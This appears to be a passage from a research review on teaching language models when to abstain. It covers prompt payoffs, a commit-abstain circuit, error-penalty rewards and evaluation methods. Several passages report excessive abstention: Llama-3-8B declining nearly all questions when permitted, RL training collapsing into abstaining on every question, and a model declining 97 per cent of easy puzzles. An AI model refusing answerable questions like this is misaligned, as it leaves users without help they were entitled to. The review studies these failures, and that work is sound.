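| GPT-5 mini | Plain | 97.0% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | Permission to abstain | 29.0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Plain | 99.9% | 44.4% |
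| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Permission to abstain | 70.4% | 32.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | Plain | 96.3% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Permission to abstain | 0.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% |

Simply permitting abstention made Llama extremely cautious, and the I-CALM prompt prevented this. But if the models had judged their chances accurately and followed the payoffs, more than 70 per cent of their answers would have been right. The actual figures were 64.5 per cent for GPT-5 mini, 67.8 per cent for Gemini and 48.5 per cent for Llama.

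Zong and colleagues also tried extreme payoffs on GPT-5 mini. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100 should raise the confidence threshold for answering from 70 to over 99 per cent, but the share of answers that were wrong stayed at about 42 per cent. Offering 40 points for abstaining reduced that share to 28.5 per cent. With that payoff the model should never answer, because a right answer earns only one point, but it still answered about two-thirds of the questions it would have got right. The model seems to respond to a large reward for abstaining without working out which choice would earn more points.

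### The decision inside the network

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on both answerable questions and questions that have no definite answer or lack necessary information.

Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible token a score. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention. A positive margin predicts that the model will answer, and the sign of the margin matched what the models did in 97.6 per cent of cases.

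The margin tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models carried information about which questions they could answer. But the margin was still positive for 27 per cent of unanswerable questions.

To find the components responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each attention head, which moves information between tokens, and to each feed-forward layer, which processes tokens separately. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on the others. In one run the training also pushed every gate open, and in another it pushed every gate closed. The components that mattered were those whose gates resisted this pressure, a median of 5.2 per cent of the total.

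Components that favour answering tended to act earlier in the network than those that favour abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the decision to answer. When Nguyen and colleagues moderately amplified the abstaining components, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell from 29.6 to 19.7 per cent, but the share of answerable questions that they declined rose from 32.0 to 41.5 per cent. Amplification made the models more cautious but no better at telling answerable from unanswerable questions.

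A small classifier using the activity of these components did better. It made the right decision 81 per cent of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the models' own margins did, and reduced needless abstentions from 32 to 13 per cent. The components therefore contained information that the models weren't using well. However, Nguyen and colleagues did not study the errors the theorems concern, which are false answers to answerable questions, such as a wrong date for a birthday that wasn't in the model's training data.

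A little training may be enough to make a model abstain when it notices that a question is unanswerable. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, found that reasoning models often notice a missing premise, then invent an assumption and answer anyway. They trained Qwen3 models on one unanswerable arithmetic problem to match copies of themselves that had been told to abstain. Ten training updates improved abstention on seven benchmarks, including history and graduate-level science. For the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, this worked better than training on more than a thousand examples. A single arithmetic problem can't have taught the models much about history, so they could probably already recognise many unanswerable questions.

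### Training with a penalty for errors

Mohamadi and colleagues changed the reward used in reinforcement learning. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If q is the chance of being right, answering has a positive expected reward when

q − λ(1 − q) > 0, or q > λ/(1 + λ)

A penalty of 1 therefore gives a threshold of 50 per cent, and a penalty of 10 gives 91 per cent. *TIAR* (2026) also derives the 50 per cent threshold. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the penalty at 1 and varies the reward for abstention, r, which gives a threshold of (1 + r)/2.

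Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each penalty. They used Qwen3.5-4B for difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, and Qwen3-1.7B for MedMCQA, a set of short medical exam questions. They also tested the medical models on MedQA, which has much longer questions about individual patients. Each cell in the table gives the share of questions answered, then the share of those answers that were right.

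| Penalty λ | Threshold | MATH | MedMCQA | MedQA (not used in training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100%, 89% | 100%, 50% | 100%, 53% |
| 1 | 50% | 94%, 93% | 54%, 59% | 76%, 57% |
| 2 | 67% | 92%, 93% | 21%, 76% | 26%, 73% |
| 5 | 83% | 87%, 94% | 7%, 87% | 6%, 86% |
| 10 | 91% | 66%, 96% | Under 1%, – | Under 1%, – |

On MATH, a penalty of 1 reduced errors from 11.4 to 6.3 per 100 questions and reduced right answers by only about one. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removed another 2.5 errors but also 19 right answers. That is still worthwhile if an error is as bad as ten lost right answers.

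The medical models had less knowledge, so they had to decline far more questions to become reliable. Their behaviour carried over well to MedQA, but MedQA covers the same subject with a different form of question.

Training can also lead a model to abstain on every question. It usually involves sampling several responses to a question and reinforcing those that score above the group's average. Early in training, most answers are wrong, so abstentions score relatively well. If every response becomes an abstention, all of them get the same reward and the model can't learn anything more from it. *KARL* (2026) reports this irreversible collapse with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) adds that the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model can also lose its effect.

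Excessive abstention can be temporary. One of Mohamadi and colleagues' models declined 97 per cent of easy logic puzzles partway through training. That rate later fell back to about 10 per cent, while the model still declined most of the hard puzzles. Rewards for stated confidence can still lead to excessive abstention. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that training with a Brier-score reward raised a Qwen3 model's abstention rate on mathematics questions from 3 to 99 per cent.

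### One model for every threshold

A single model that adapts to a stated penalty would be more practical than a separate model for each penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one on MATH, with each prompt stating a penalty chosen at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across these penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. It behaved much like a model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five.

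If a model ignores the penalty stated in the prompt, its expected reward depends only on the average penalty. Training can therefore make good progress by fitting the model's behavior to that average before the model learns to adjust to the penalty in each prompt.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar failure. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, with a threshold t drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and the matching penalty of t/(1 − t). The model hardly responded to the threshold, and it abstained too often even at t = 0. The average penalty may explain this failure too. Because t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1, its average over all thresholds is infinite, and a model that ignored the threshold would do best to answer only when certain.

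They had more success by training the model to state its confidence p and abstaining on its behalf whenever p was below t. To derive a reward for this, they rescaled the points so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 2t − 1. The expected reward for answering is 2q − 1, so answering still pays only when q > t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward is

2p − p² for a right answer, and −p² for a wrong one

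This is the same as Damani and colleagues' reward, correctness minus the Brier score. Training a model to state accurate confidence therefore prepares it for every threshold, as long as something outside the model decides whether to answer.

On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, the trained model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.79 after training on correctness alone. Its accuracy was also slightly higher, at 39.5 per cent against 36.1. If it abstained whenever its confidence fell below 50 per cent, it would make the right decision 78 per cent of the time, either by answering correctly or by declining a question it would have got wrong. Always abstaining would be right about 60 per cent of the time.

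The researchers then tested the model on SimpleQA without further training. AUROC rose from 0.56 for the original model to 0.70, so some of what it learned from mathematics carried over to factual questions. They call this a transferable skill, but it would still leave many hallucinations. The model got only about 6 per cent of the questions right, so abstaining on every question would be the right decision 94 per cent of the time. If the model answered only when its confidence was above 50 per cent, it would make the right decision 54 per cent of the time and give wrong answers to at least 40 per cent of the questions.

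Moon tried to train OLMo 3 7B directly to follow thresholds. After training with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the model answered 31 per cent of questions at 0.5 but only 17 per cent at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A version trained with four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64, 27 and 5 per cent answered at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.75. Training on a wider range of thresholds may help, but Moon trained this version only once and used more examples.

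### When reasoning training reduces abstention

Several studies found that training models to reason makes them abstain less often when they should. *AbstentionBench* (2025) compared reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were based on. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions, even in mathematics and science, where they had received the most training. Letting one model, s1.1, reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention either stayed the same or got worse.

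*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same pattern in newer models, which reasoned at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Rewarding efficient reasoning made them better at abstaining.

These results don't contradict the gains that Mohamadi and colleagues report, because the rewards and the questions both differ. Ordinary reasoning training usually rewards right answers and scores an abstention no higher than an error, which creates the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe. And a model that learns to decline problems it finds too hard won't necessarily notice when a problem has no answer.

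### How to judge a claimed success

A model that makes fewer errors hasn't necessarily learned when to abstain, because declining questions at random would also reduce errors. An evaluator can check whether it has learned this by varying the abstention threshold, comparing errors at equal coverage (the share of questions answered), and examining the questions the model declined.

A test of whether a model has learned when to abstain should ask the same questions at several thresholds and with no threshold. Coverage should fall as the threshold rises, and the model should never answer a question that it declined at a lower threshold. The test should also vary the wording of the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, Moon's first trained version of OLMo 3 answered about 1 per cent of questions, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to more than 93 per cent. If a developer has trained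 a separate model for each penalty, the test should compare those models instead.

A plot of the share of answers that are wrong against coverage is a flat line under random abstention, which removes right and wrong answers in proportion. A model that only abstains more moves along its existing curve, while one that chooses better when to abstain has a lower curve. The curve for a simple alternative, such as keeping the answers with the highest stated confidence, is a useful comparison. At 56 per cent coverage, this alternative left GPT-5 mini with 32.3 per cent of its answers wrong, compared with 35.5 per cent for the I-CALM prompt. For Llama-3-8B, I-CALM did better, with 51.5 per cent wrong compared with 57.1 per cent for the alternative.

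Zong and colleagues asked the model for its best guess after each abstention. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5 mini declined about 44 under the I-CALM prompt, and its guesses were wrong on 35 of them and right on 9. It had therefore withheld 64 per cent of its errors and 19 per cent of its right answers. The difference between these shares is 0.44. It would be 0 for random abstention and 1 for perfect abstention.

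Mohamadi and colleagues instead gave the declined questions to the model trained without a penalty. On MATH, that model correctly answered 88 per cent of all questions, but only 34 per cent of those declined by the model trained with a penalty of 1. It correctly answered 75 per cent of those declined at a penalty of 10. Abstaining on this last group is reasonable for someone who wants 91 per cent certainty, but far too cautious for someone content with 50 per cent. At any threshold t, a model that abstains correctly would have got less than a share t of its declined questions right. This is an average, so it is worth checking separately for each topic and level of difficulty.

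Finally, an evaluator would need to repeat the tests on subjects that the abstention training did not cover, and check whether the model has learned about its own knowledge or only which questions are generally hard. Moon found that OLMo 3 was no better at choosing which questions to answer when trained on estimates of its own accuracy than when trained on estimates of another model's accuracy. In a single run with Qwen2.5-7B, training on estimates of the model's own accuracy did help. To test for the hallucinations that the theorems predict, an evaluator would also need a model with public training data, to see whether it declines questions whose answers are missing from the data and still answers equally obscure questions whose answers are in the data.
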